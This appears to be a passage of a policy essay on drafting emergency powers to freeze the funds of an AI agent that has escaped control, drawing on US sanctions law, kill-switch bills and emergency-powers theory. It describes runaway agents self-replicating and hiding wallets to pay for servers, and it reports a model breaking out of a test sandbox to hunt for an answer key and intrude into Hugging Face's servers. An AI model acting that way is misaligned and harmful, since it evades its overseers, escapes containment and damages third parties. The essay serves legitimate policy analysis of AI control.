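# Designing standing emergency financial powers: triggers, sunset clauses and protection against mission creep

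## What standing emergency financial powers are, and why AI has raised the question

A standing emergency financial power is a law, passed in advance, that lets a government stop money from moving once a stated emergency exists. Governments created most of these powers for wars and disputes with other states, and now use them mainly for sanctions. A finance ministry names a person, company or foreign government, and every bank in its jurisdiction must freeze the target's assets. People who work on payments and on AI have begun to discuss a newer use, cutting off the funds of an AI system that has escaped the control of the people responsible for it.

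Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and gives it a bank card and a cryptocurrency wallet for purchases. The staff then find that the agent no longer follows their instructions. It has copied itself onto servers at several hosting firms and is paying the rent partly from the company's accounts and partly from a second wallet that nobody at the company knew about. The staff can cancel the card, but they cannot control the second wallet and do not know where all the copies are. An official at the finance ministry wants to stop the payments within the hour, reasoning that an agent without money cannot rent more servers and will eventually lose the ones it has.

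The case is invented, but parts of it are already on the market. In February 2026, Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, described Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project named Conway. The agent must earn the money it runs on. It monitors its wallet balance, spends less when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero, so emptying the wallet would shut it down. It uses stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar) to rent Linux servers and pay for AI models through a marketplace that requires no account, identity check or human registration.

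### What the law has to settle

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, an American government facing a sudden crisis often had no statute to act under. According to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report for the research service of the US Congress, the president usually acted anyway, at the risk of impeachment and personal liability, and Congress decided afterwards whether to ratify the action or indemnify him. A standing power authorizes action in advance. Anyone drafting one has to decide seven things.

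- The trigger is the set of facts that must exist, and the finding an official must make, before anyone can use the power. Here it would be some version of "this AI system is out of control", with a standard of proof attached.
- The decision-maker is whoever makes that finding and signs the order. It might be a president, a minister, a regulator or a judge.
- Scope covers whose property the order reaches, which transactions it stops and which firms have to obey it.
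- Duration is how long an order runs before it lapses by itself.
- Renewal is the act that carries an order, or the law itself, past its end date. A great deal depends on who must perform it and what evidence they must show.
- Review is a check by somebody other than the decision-maker, usually a court or a legislature. It can come before the order, soon after it or at long intervals.
- Remedy is what people get when an order hits them wrongly: the release of their money, permission to pay wages out of it in the meantime, perhaps compensation.

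A drafter can loosen one limit on a power by tightening another. A loose trigger does less damage if the order expires after three days than if a minister can renew it indefinitely, and if an official may act on thin evidence, a judge should review the decision soon afterwards.

The official in the story wants a freeze, which American law calls blocking. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, explains in *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* that blocking immediately bars transfers or dealings of any kind in the property, while title stays with the owner. A seizure takes title away. After the September 2001 attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress that the president needed "more than a freeze" against terrorist funds. Congress agreed to allow confiscation, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the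 country by a foreign state or by foreigners. As of 2024, Casey and colleagues knew of only one use of this power, the taking of Iraqi government property in March 2003.

Freezing a runaway AI agent's funds is enough in an emergency. The agent can no longer spend the money on servers, and the money can be returned if the official turns out to be wrong. A court can decide later whether it should be forfeited.

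End dates also come in two easily confused kinds. A sunset clause in a law ends the power itself unless the legislature renews it, while an expiry date in an order ends one use of the power and leaves it available for future use. The main American law for freezing assets, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), has no sunset clause, but each emergency a president declares under it lapses after a year unless the president continues it.

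Even when a sunset clause takes effect, the activity that the law allowed may continue under another power. When the Export Administration Act, the statute behind US export controls, lapsed temporarily in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in force under the balance-of-payments emergency Richard Nixon had declared in 1971. A drafter who puts an end date on a new power therefore has to check which older powers could be used for the same purpose.

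### Where the American model came from

IEEPA replaced much of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had interpreted very broadly. Section 5(b) of the 1917 act let the president regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange dealings and transfers of credit abroad in wartime. On 6 March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt relied on that section to suspend all transactions at every bank in the country for four days. The legal basis was doubtful because the United States was at peace and the transactions were mostly domestic. The previous administration had considered the same step, and its attorney general had thought there was only a "shoe string" of legal support for it.

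Three days after the proclamation, Congress ratified it and widened section 5(b) to cover any national emergency a president declared. The House had no copies of the bill, so the Speaker read a draft aloud, and members passed it after 38 minutes of debate. Of the episodes in this history, this one comes closest to the hour that the official in the invented case has. Congress could evidently legislate in three days, but what it passed so quickly remained law until 1977.

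Later presidents used the wider section for purposes that had little to do with the emergencies they cited. Harry Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War, and blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. OFAC dates from then, according to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*. Truman's successors relied on the same declaration to impose sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia, and in 1968 Lyndon Johnson cited it to limit American companies' investment abroad.

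In the 1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias found four declared emergencies still in force, the oldest of them Roosevelt's from 1933, and at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit. Casey and colleagues list the complaints of the House committee that rewrote the Trading with the Enemy Act. The act did not require presidents to consult Congress or report to it. It set no time limit on an emergency and gave Congress no way to end one. It did not limit the economic powers or the circumstances for using them, and presidents' actions under it rarely had much to do with the emergency they had declared. The act had little of the seven parts above beyond a decision-maker and a very broad scope.

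Congress responded with two laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) governs how a president declares, continues and ends any national emergency. A year later, IEEPA gave presidents a new and somewhat smaller set of economic powers to use in such an emergency, and Congress limited the presidential powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime again. The House committee wrote that emergencies are by nature "rare and brief".

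### How the two acts fit together

An American freeze under these laws goes through four steps.

1. The president declares a national emergency. To use IEEPA, the president must find that the country's economy, foreign policy or national security faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies at least in substantial part abroad. The NEA requires the president to send the declaration to Congress immediately, to publish it and to specify which statutes the government will use. IEEPA adds a report explaining the threat and the planned response.
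2. The declaration unlocks the powers in those statutes. Casey and colleagues count 117 emergency statutes under the NEA, of which presidents cite IEEPA most often. It lets the president regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange transactions and bank transfers that involve a foreign interest, and block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.
3. The president issues a blocking order against particular people or a described class of them. OFAC administers the order, and anyone in the United States who holds the property must keep it where it is. Since 2001 IEEPA has also expressly allowed the government to block property while an investigation is still under way.
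4. The president reports to Congress every six months. On each anniversary the emergency ends unless the president has published a notice continuing it. The president can end it sooner, and so can Congress by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The yearly notice makes renewal easy, because the president both declares the emergency and extends it, without a vote. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis was still in effect in 2024.

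IEEPA might not apply to the runaway agent. If an American company built the agent, and it runs on American servers and spends from American accounts, the threat may have no substantial foreign source and the property no foreign owner. One overseas hosting firm or foreign investor might change the answer, and an official with an hour to act would have a strong incentive to find one. Incentives like this are how the 1917 act came to cover so much.

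### Why money looks like a way to control AI

In September 2025 Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, argued for governing AI agents through the payment system. His article, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, appeared on a blog where Bank staff publish their own views, which are not necessarily the Bank's. Denton notes that many proposals for regulating AI target the computing power needed to train a model. Advanced chips are a convenient target because governments can detect and count them and few firms make them. But controlling training does little about a model that has already been released. What such a model can do depends heavily on the tools it gets, and Denton regards money as one of the most powerful. An agent that can pay can hire people for tasks it finds hard, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise.

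Denton argues that payments share the features that make chips governable. They come in amounts that a regulator can measure and cap. They pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can see and refuse transactions. Laws on money laundering and sanctions already require them to do so. Even imperfect enforcement can impose enough friction to matter. Denton also stresses that a government can restore agents' access to payments if fears about them prove overstated. His possible rules include a register of wallets that agents control, caps on what those wallets can spend, and "pre-positioned denial of service powers against agents in high-risk situations".

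That last item is a standing emergency power under another name. Denton suggests that the central bank might hold it where financial stability is at stake, or perhaps a new authority. The only trigger he gives is "high-risk situations", and he does not discuss duration, renewal or remedy. These omissions are understandable in an article of that length, but they leave most of the drafting still to be done.

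Cryptocurrency is the obvious difficulty. Denton replies that most economic activity still touches the regulated system, so governments can watch the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and back. The Conway marketplace weakens that reply, because an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers never has to use one of these exchanges.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that the research group IC3 published in June, covers the problem at more length. One section discusses what it calls unstoppable autonomous agents, which nobody can shut down, either because someone deployed them to persist or because an ordinary agent escaped its confines and copied itself. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, has no operator who could suspend such an agent or reverse its payments, and the agent's wallet doesn't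 have to carry a name. Financial regulation mostly applies to businesses that run a service, and Allen and colleagues think it is unclear to whom the law would apply if no human directs the agent's transactions.

Yet the same survey contains the best reason to think a freeze could work. The new protocols for payments by agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins. Circle and Tether, the companies behind the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Denton had expected something similar, since even decentralised networks tend to develop a few central nodes. The official may therefore do best to call a stablecoin issuer, although that won't help if the agent has moved its savings into a currency such as ether, which has no issuer.

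Some controls could be technical. Allen and colleagues discuss spending caps and automatic circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) includes a proposal for kill switches in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. These controls would act faster than any ministry, but only if somebody had installed them, which is unlikely for a wallet that nobody knew about.

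It is harder to judge how close the invented case is to a real one. Allen and colleagues say models cannot yet copy themselves onto outside servers, citing tests in which models managed many of the tasks involved but struggled with identity verification. But those tests used earlier models, and a marketplace that doesn't check identities removes the step that gave them the most trouble. Another doubt seems to me more serious for the whole idea of a financial off switch.

 

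(Correction: that last sentence is garbled. It should read: "A different doubt is more serious for the whole idea of a financial off switch.")

Denton writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, at least in today's economy. That holds for an agent that rents its servers. But Allen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and an agent with that skill might break into servers instead of renting them. Freezing its funds would not stop it from doing so.

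Senior officials have discussed related powers without proposing a freeze. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech on AI agents, *Agents of change* (2026), at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. She suggested that the Bank's simulation work could explore kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch would apply to everyone's trading, whereas a freeze would apply only to one agent's money. On payments, Breeden talked mainly about consent, disputes and liability, though she conceded that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

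Legislators have drafted emergency powers over AI that leave money out. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down its model. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would let a minister shut down data centres and the AI systems in them; the Commons had not considered it by early June 2026. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, as ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Lieu's bill and Sobel's amendment, neither of which mentions funds, both work through a company or a building that the government can find. An AI agent that pays for its own hosting at scattered firms may no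 longer depend on either.

A legislature could respond to that gap in three ways. It could create a broad power now that can be used quickly, because nobody can predict what form the emergency will take. It could create a narrow one, with strict limits on what triggers it, how long an order lasts and what it can be used for, because such broad powers have outlasted their emergencies before. Or it could create none, and rely on existing laws and its ability to pass another if one is needed.

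## The case for a fast, broad power written in advance

A broad freeze power would let a finance minister act on a reasonable suspicion that an AI system had slipped out of control, without asking a judge first. The order could cover any account or wallet the system might use, and it would last until the minister lifted it. Courts and the legislature would review the order afterwards. Nobody seems to have drafted such a law for the financial system, but the arguments for one are older than AI and begin with how little time a government might have to act.

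### The first hour

A stablecoin issuer can freeze the runaway agent's tokens only until the agent swaps them for ether, and the swap may take less than a minute. The agent has good reason to make the swap if it learns that a freeze is coming, so the government can't give notice or hold a hearing first. Delay also gives the agent time to rent more servers and run more copies of itself, each of which can earn and hide its own money. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

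*AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that gives some idea of the pace. OpenAI had given a model a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. The model broke out to look for the answer key online, took tens of thousands of actions and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform for AI developers.

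OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause any agent that an AI monitor flags unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Under a government freeze on the same principle, officials would stop the money first and check afterwards. But OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, better detection could gain far more time than a faster order.

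### Acting without a suitable law

A government that lacks a suitable power in a crisis can wait or stretch an old law. In the banking crisis of 1933, one administration waited and the next stretched an old law, though both had the same "shoe string" of authority. Similarly, in March 2008 the Federal Reserve scrambled to prevent the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Fed, said it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, an essay in Law & Liberty, quotes his remark. It calls the improvising that March understandable, but faults officials for persistently failing to define any principles for responding to the crisis.

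At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government believed that a tester had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

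Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely relied on export-control rules, which let it impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by letter. Those rules were written for goods and technical information, and Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Unless Washington accepts wider safety rules for AI, the department may have no tool except such one-off private directives.

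The June order supports passing a law in advance, but gives little support for making that law broad. The government's trouble came from borrowing a power written for another purpose, not from being slow. As a result, an order about foreigners cut off everybody. The order also applied to a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and some people suspected a vendetta. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". A broad statute would remove the doubt about legality without providing those standards.

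### Why leave the trigger loose?

The argument for breadth is that a legislature cannot describe an emergency it has never seen. Its best-known proponent is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt argued that because "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated", the sovereign must be free to decide both whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do about it. Criddle (2010) writes in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* that few legal scholars have taken up this theory with as much enthusiasm and sophistication as Adrian Vermeule of Harvard.

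Schmitt's premise is easier to accept than his conclusion, and American financial law offers some support for the premise. In 1932 Congress let the Federal Reserve lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase that defines very little. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* recounts that in September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company that had disclosed enormous losses on credit derivatives. If Congress had tried in 1932 to list the firms and dangers it had in mind, it would hardly have included an insurer with losses on credit derivatives.

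The AI Kill Switch Act, Representative Ted Lieu's bill on shutting down AI models, contains a more recent example. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. A draft with the testing exclusion, published by Lieu's office, is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as an answer to that incident, even though the bill might have given the Homeland Security Secretary no power to issue an order about it.

 

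Opponents of a broad power will find this evidence the hardest to dismiss. A drafter could close this gap by deleting the exclusion, but the next incident may expose another.

Research on preparing for AI emergencies supports a broad power less than it first appears to. Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to one or which warning signs to watch. A legislature that wrote an exact trigger today would partly be guessing. But a minister with broad discretion would be guessing too, and would have to decide questions during an emergency that specialists have not yet settled. The RAND team recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, require incident reports, and rehearse the response.

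*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards fixed rules. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese guidelines already sort incidents at AI services into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers commit in advance to specific safety measures once a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes, which in this comparison would include a freeze on funds. Their work supports preparing early, but they assume that thresholds can be defined beforehand, which Schmitt denied.

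### Posner and Vermeule on who should decide

A loose trigger leaves an official to judge when the power is needed. Vermeule and Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, have given the fullest modern defence of that discretion. Their two books on the subject cover emergencies in general, mainly terrorism and financial crises.

*Terror in the Balance* (2007) compares how well the executive, legislatures and courts can judge how much liberty to give up for security in an emergency. The executive has the intelligence reports and the staff, and it can act the same day. A legislature has to assemble a majority, and judges hear a case months later and know mostly what the parties tell them. Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive will make mistakes, but they doubt that judges who tried to correct it during the emergency would do any better. They therefore argue that courts should let a measure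 stand if the government has some rational basis for it. They also dispute the "ratchet" theory that each emergency leaves behind permanent powers.

*The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that presidents are restrained in practice mostly by politics. A president who abuses a power loses public trust, and with it the votes and cooperation needed for everything else. Statutes restrain presidents less, because they are often vague and the executive usually interprets them first. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the responses to the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial meltdown. Congress delegated large new powers to the executive in both cases, which they attribute to broad political processes, with legal and constitutional limits playing little part.

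The theory fits the start of a freeze quite well. The finance ministry can see the transactions and phone the stablecoin issuer, which a judge called at night cannot do. But the history of the Trading with the Enemy Act is a problem for anyone who doubts that emergency powers ratchet up. Congress widened the act for a bank holiday in 1933, and presidents were still using it for other purposes 35 years later.

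The two books are also in tension. If statutes hardly bind the executive, then strict limits on a freeze power would hamper the government very little, and there would be no strong reason to leave them out. Posner and Vermeule could answer that limits slow down a careful official without stopping a reckless one. The bank crisis of 1933 fits that answer, since legal doubt did not stop Roosevelt. But their answer also suggests that the law has some effect on people who take it seriously, and a legislature may reasonably expect some of them to hold office.

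### What AI safety groups are asking for

Groups that campaign on AI risk also want speed, but most of what they ask for is compatible with legal limits. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that "every second counts" in an emergency and that governments have no means ready to shut down several companies' systems at once. The group describes its kill switch as mainly a set of procedures. It suggests regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for firms that refuse. None of this requires exempting ministers' decisions from court review.

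ControlAI and several similar groups have endorsed Lieu's bill, which includes an appeal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a comparable position in an essay he published days before the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

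### How an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is the closest existing template for a fast emergency power over AI, although it covers AI models and does not cover money. The steps below come from the 13 July draft. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill as introduced gives the same coverage tests, reporting deadline and penalties.

1. A company that learns of a covered incident has 15 days to report it to the Department of Homeland Security.
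2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident "has occurred". The draft sets no standard of proof and does not require a judge's approval.
3. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That can mean suspending one account, stopping the model from producing any output, or shutting it down. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies this, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
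4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The Secretary has five days to answer the petition, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, if it files within 60 days of the order. The draft gives the court no deadline.
7. A company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For other violations, such as having no working means of shutdown, the maximum is $2 million a day.

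The draft sets no expiry date for an order. It also does not require the Secretary to lift an order when the incident is over, or to show again that the danger persists. If a company loses its petition and does not go to court within 60 days, the draft provides no further way to seek review.

In some respects the procedure is slower and narrower than its supporters suggest. A 15-day reporting deadline makes little sense when the order takes effect immediately. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires reports within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent moving money could finish long before any of these deadlines.

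The draft also requires that an incident "has occurred" before the Secretary can use the power. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a broader test, saying the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the draft, evidence of a credible risk is relevant to the graduated controls that companies may have to build. The difference between the two tests is smaller than it looks, because some covered incidents need not hurt anyone, such as a model hiding an action from a monitoring system. The bill also defines loss of control widely.

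Under this procedure, only the company under the order can petition or go to court. A frozen account may hold money that belongs to customers or that the company owes its employees, and if the same rules applied to a freeze, none of them could challenge it. Lieu's bill largely avoids this problem.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. At the end of November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, so the bill would have a well-placed sponsor if it had to start again in the new Democratic House. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in mid-September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*,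 reported no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. People who want the power written in advance can cite this slow progress to support their case. Congress passed the 1933 banking law in a day, but four months after the Hugging Face breach, Lieu's bill was still in committee.

### After the first hours

The need for speed supports a quick first order, but it is a much weaker reason to let the government keep acting without a hearing three weeks later. By then the ministry has transaction records, statements from the company and written claims from people who say some of the money is theirs, and a judge can review all of it. The government skipped the hearing at the start because the money might have disappeared in the meantime, and the freeze now prevents that.

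Defenders of a broad power make a serious argument that the government should err towards keeping a freeze. An escaped system may still be running in the third week, with idle copies that cost little, and it could read the statute to learn when the order expires. If a judge releases a wallet because the government cannot yet prove who controls it, the system can convert the contents to ether within a minute, and no later ruling will bring them back. A person whose money stays frozen too long can at least get it back, perhaps with compensation.

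This is a good reason to let a freeze last as long as the danger does, but not to excuse the minister from showing that the danger continues. A law could keep the money frozen while a judge considers an extension, so that it isn't released by accident when a deadline passes. A mistaken freeze can also do permanent harm, since a small firm that misses its payroll may not survive to collect compensation.

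Posner and Vermeule would add that a judge in the third week still knows less than the ministry. That may be true of secret intelligence about a terrorist plot. But many disputes over a freeze would be about who owns a wallet or whether a payment is really wages, and courts routinely decide such questions.

The remaining argument for a broad power is that politics will restrain the minister where the law does not. That restraint works best when the target can draw public attention. Anthropic announced the June order itself, and within days lawyers and journalists were publicly questioning the order. A small business owner whose account was frozen because an agent once paid the business could not count on the same attention.

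## The case for a power bound by strict statutory limits

Supporters of strict limits accept much of the argument for speed, but they disagree with Posner and Vermeule about the weeks after the first order. They would let that order run only until elected representatives can meet and vote, and it would lapse without their approval. The business owner with the frozen account would then know the date by which the government had to justify the order, whether or not journalists covered the freeze.

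Elizabeth Goitein works on emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, she argues that an emergency power is meant to last only "until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act". Once Congress can act, bypassing it is no longer justified.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

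Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, developed a detailed version of this view in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote after the September 2001 attacks and which mainly concerns detention without charge. He feared that each attack would produce harsher laws that never went away. He doubted that insisting on every right at all times would prevent this, because frightened voters would back politicians who brushed the objections aside. He proposed giving the government extraordinary powers at once and making them steadily harder to keep.

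He called the device a supermajoritarian escalator. The table applies his percentages to the US Congress, assuming that every member votes.

| Stage | How long it lasts | House votes needed (of 435) | Senate votes needed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| Simple majority | Two or three months | 218 | 51 |
| 60 per cent | Two months | 261 | 60 |
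| 70 per cent | Two months | 305 | 70 |
| 80 per cent | Two months at a time | 348 | 80 |

The emergency reaches the last row after six or seven months, and from then on 21 senators can end it. Ackerman thought modern societies were too divided to produce 80 per cent majorities for long unless the attacks continued, so most emergencies would lapse as the required majority rose.

He expected the later votes to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has reason to use the powers with restraint. The governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the nation's saviour when the emergency depends on its opponents' votes. A legislator who is uneasy about the powers can vote for them twice, then vote against them without looking soft on terrorism.

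The escalator also gives the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes, since a scandal could make it lose the next vote. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all the documents. The committees would brief the legislature before each extension.

South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. Parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by simple majority. Every later extension needs 60 per cent of the National Assembly. Ackerman admired this rule but saw its weakness, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency without opposition votes.

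Congress might have trouble attaching an escalator to a power over money. It often writes expiry dates into laws, and Ackerman sees no constitutional problem with that. Supermajority requirements are harder to defend, because one Congress would be binding the next. Ackerman defends them by arguing that the Constitution treats the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, as exceptional. He contrasts this with taxation, a power the Constitution gives Congress for constant use, and he had campaigned against a plan to require a 60 per cent House vote for tax increases. Congress also regulates banks and payments constantly, so a freeze looks more like taxation than like suspending habeas corpus. Posner and Vermeule are more permissive about supermajority rules, and have even argued that Congress may protect them from repeal by a simple majority, which Ackerman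 finds implausible.

### Making Congress vote to keep an emergency

American reform bills borrow the automatic lapse from this approach but leave out the rising majorities. The idea of an automatic lapse is older than Ackerman's essay. In 1975, while working on the NEA, members of Congress rejected an amendment that would have required congressional approval for any emergency lasting more than 30 days.

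Today Congress has to act to end an emergency, and overriding the president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants it to end. Steven Aftergood's *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (2019) described a bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, that would reverse this. The president would need a majority in both chambers to keep the emergency going, so it would end if either chamber did nothing.

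The change matters most when party leaders don't want a vote. Goitein notes that House leaders have blocked attempts to end President Trump's emergencies by changing the rules that entitle members to a vote. That tactic currently keeps an emergency in force, whereas blocking a vote under the ARTICLE ONE Act would cause the emergency to end.

The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would work as follows.

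1. As now, the president declares an emergency and names the statutes that the government will use.
2. The declaration lapses after 30 calendar days unless a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Congress also votes on the list of powers and can strike out any of them. If an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when it first convenes.
3. A committee that sits on the resolution for 10 days loses control of it. The Senate then has up to four hours to debate whether to take it up and 10 hours for the resolution itself, so a minority cannot talk it to death. The House has two hours.
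4. An approved emergency runs for a year from its declaration. Each renewal needs a new presidential order and another joint resolution.
5. If Congress does not approve, the government must stop using the powers, return unspent money to its original purpose and end any contracts it made under them. The president cannot declare another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of that term.

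Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced this version on 20 August 2026. In *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a press release from Roy's office, Roy cited the Covid-19 pandemic as a reason for the bill, while Cohen objected that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in force. Earlier versions also drew support from both parties. A Senate committee approved one by 12 votes to 2 in July 2019, according to a coalition letter published by the watchdog group POGO. In the last Congress, the Republicans Mike Crapo and James Risch and the Democrat Chris Murphy were among the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *ARTICLE ONE Act*. Bipartisan support has not been enough to pass it, and the August bill will lapse in early January unless Congress acts.

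Cohen's own bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, is stricter in most respects. Under its purpose limitation, presidents could use emergency powers "only to address" the emergency they had declared. Every emergency would end after five years, and no president could declare another on substantially the same facts. The president would report to Congress every three months instead of every six. The first deadline is looser, though, because it is 20 days on which each chamber sits, which can take much longer than a calendar month.

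Besides approval votes, Goitein suggests that Congress withhold money from programmes that abuse emergency powers. This would give Congress little control over a freeze, which costs a finance ministry almost nothing to maintain. She also wants courts to enforce the limits already in statutes. In a 2025 Supreme Court brief she co-wrote, the Brennan Center accepted that judges should give presidents wide discretion to decide what counts as an emergency, but argued that judges should still intervene when a declaration exceeds that discretion.

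### The exemption for sanctions

Both the ARTICLE ONE Act and Cohen's bill largely exempt emergencies declared under IEEPA, the asset-freezing law. If a president uses IEEPA alone, the old rules still apply, and the president can extend the emergency each year by giving notice. Cohen's bill also lets the president combine IEEPA with certain immigration and sanctions laws without losing the exemption.

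The exception covers most of the emergencies presidents have declared under the NEA. By Goitein's count, all but five emergency declarations before 2019 involved IEEPA. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2019) criticised an earlier version of the exception, added in committee, arguing that presidents had repeatedly used IEEPA to violate due process. It urged Congress to treat NEA reform as a first step.

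The two bills would change little of the text of IEEPA. The ARTICLE ONE Act would replace "concurrent resolution" with "joint resolution" in one section, and Cohen's bill would add a definition. According to its official summary, a third proposal, the *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*, would go further by limiting "any national emergency" to 30 days unless Congress affirms it. The bill went to three House committees in January 2025.

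One practical reason for the exemption is to save floor time. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, a page supporting the version in the last Congress, counted 41 emergencies in force. If the Senate used its full 14 hours on each, renewals would take 574 hours a year. Congress could reduce that by grouping the votes or moving old sanctions programmes into ordinary law, but renewals would still be a real burden for a power that presidents use routinely.

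A freeze on a runaway AI system's funds would be rare, so this reason for skipping the vote would hardly apply, but the exemption could still cover the new power. If Congress added the freeze to IEEPA, where it would seem to belong, no approval vote would follow. Even if Congress put it in a separate law with a 30-day limit, an official who found one foreign server in the case might use IEEPA instead and avoid the limit. The bills would make that more tempting, because the president would lose the exemption by combining IEEPA with most other emergency powers. A strict law would need to bar the government from using IEEPA to freeze the same funds for the same reason once an order under the new power has lapsed.

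### Anthropic's draft: a court first

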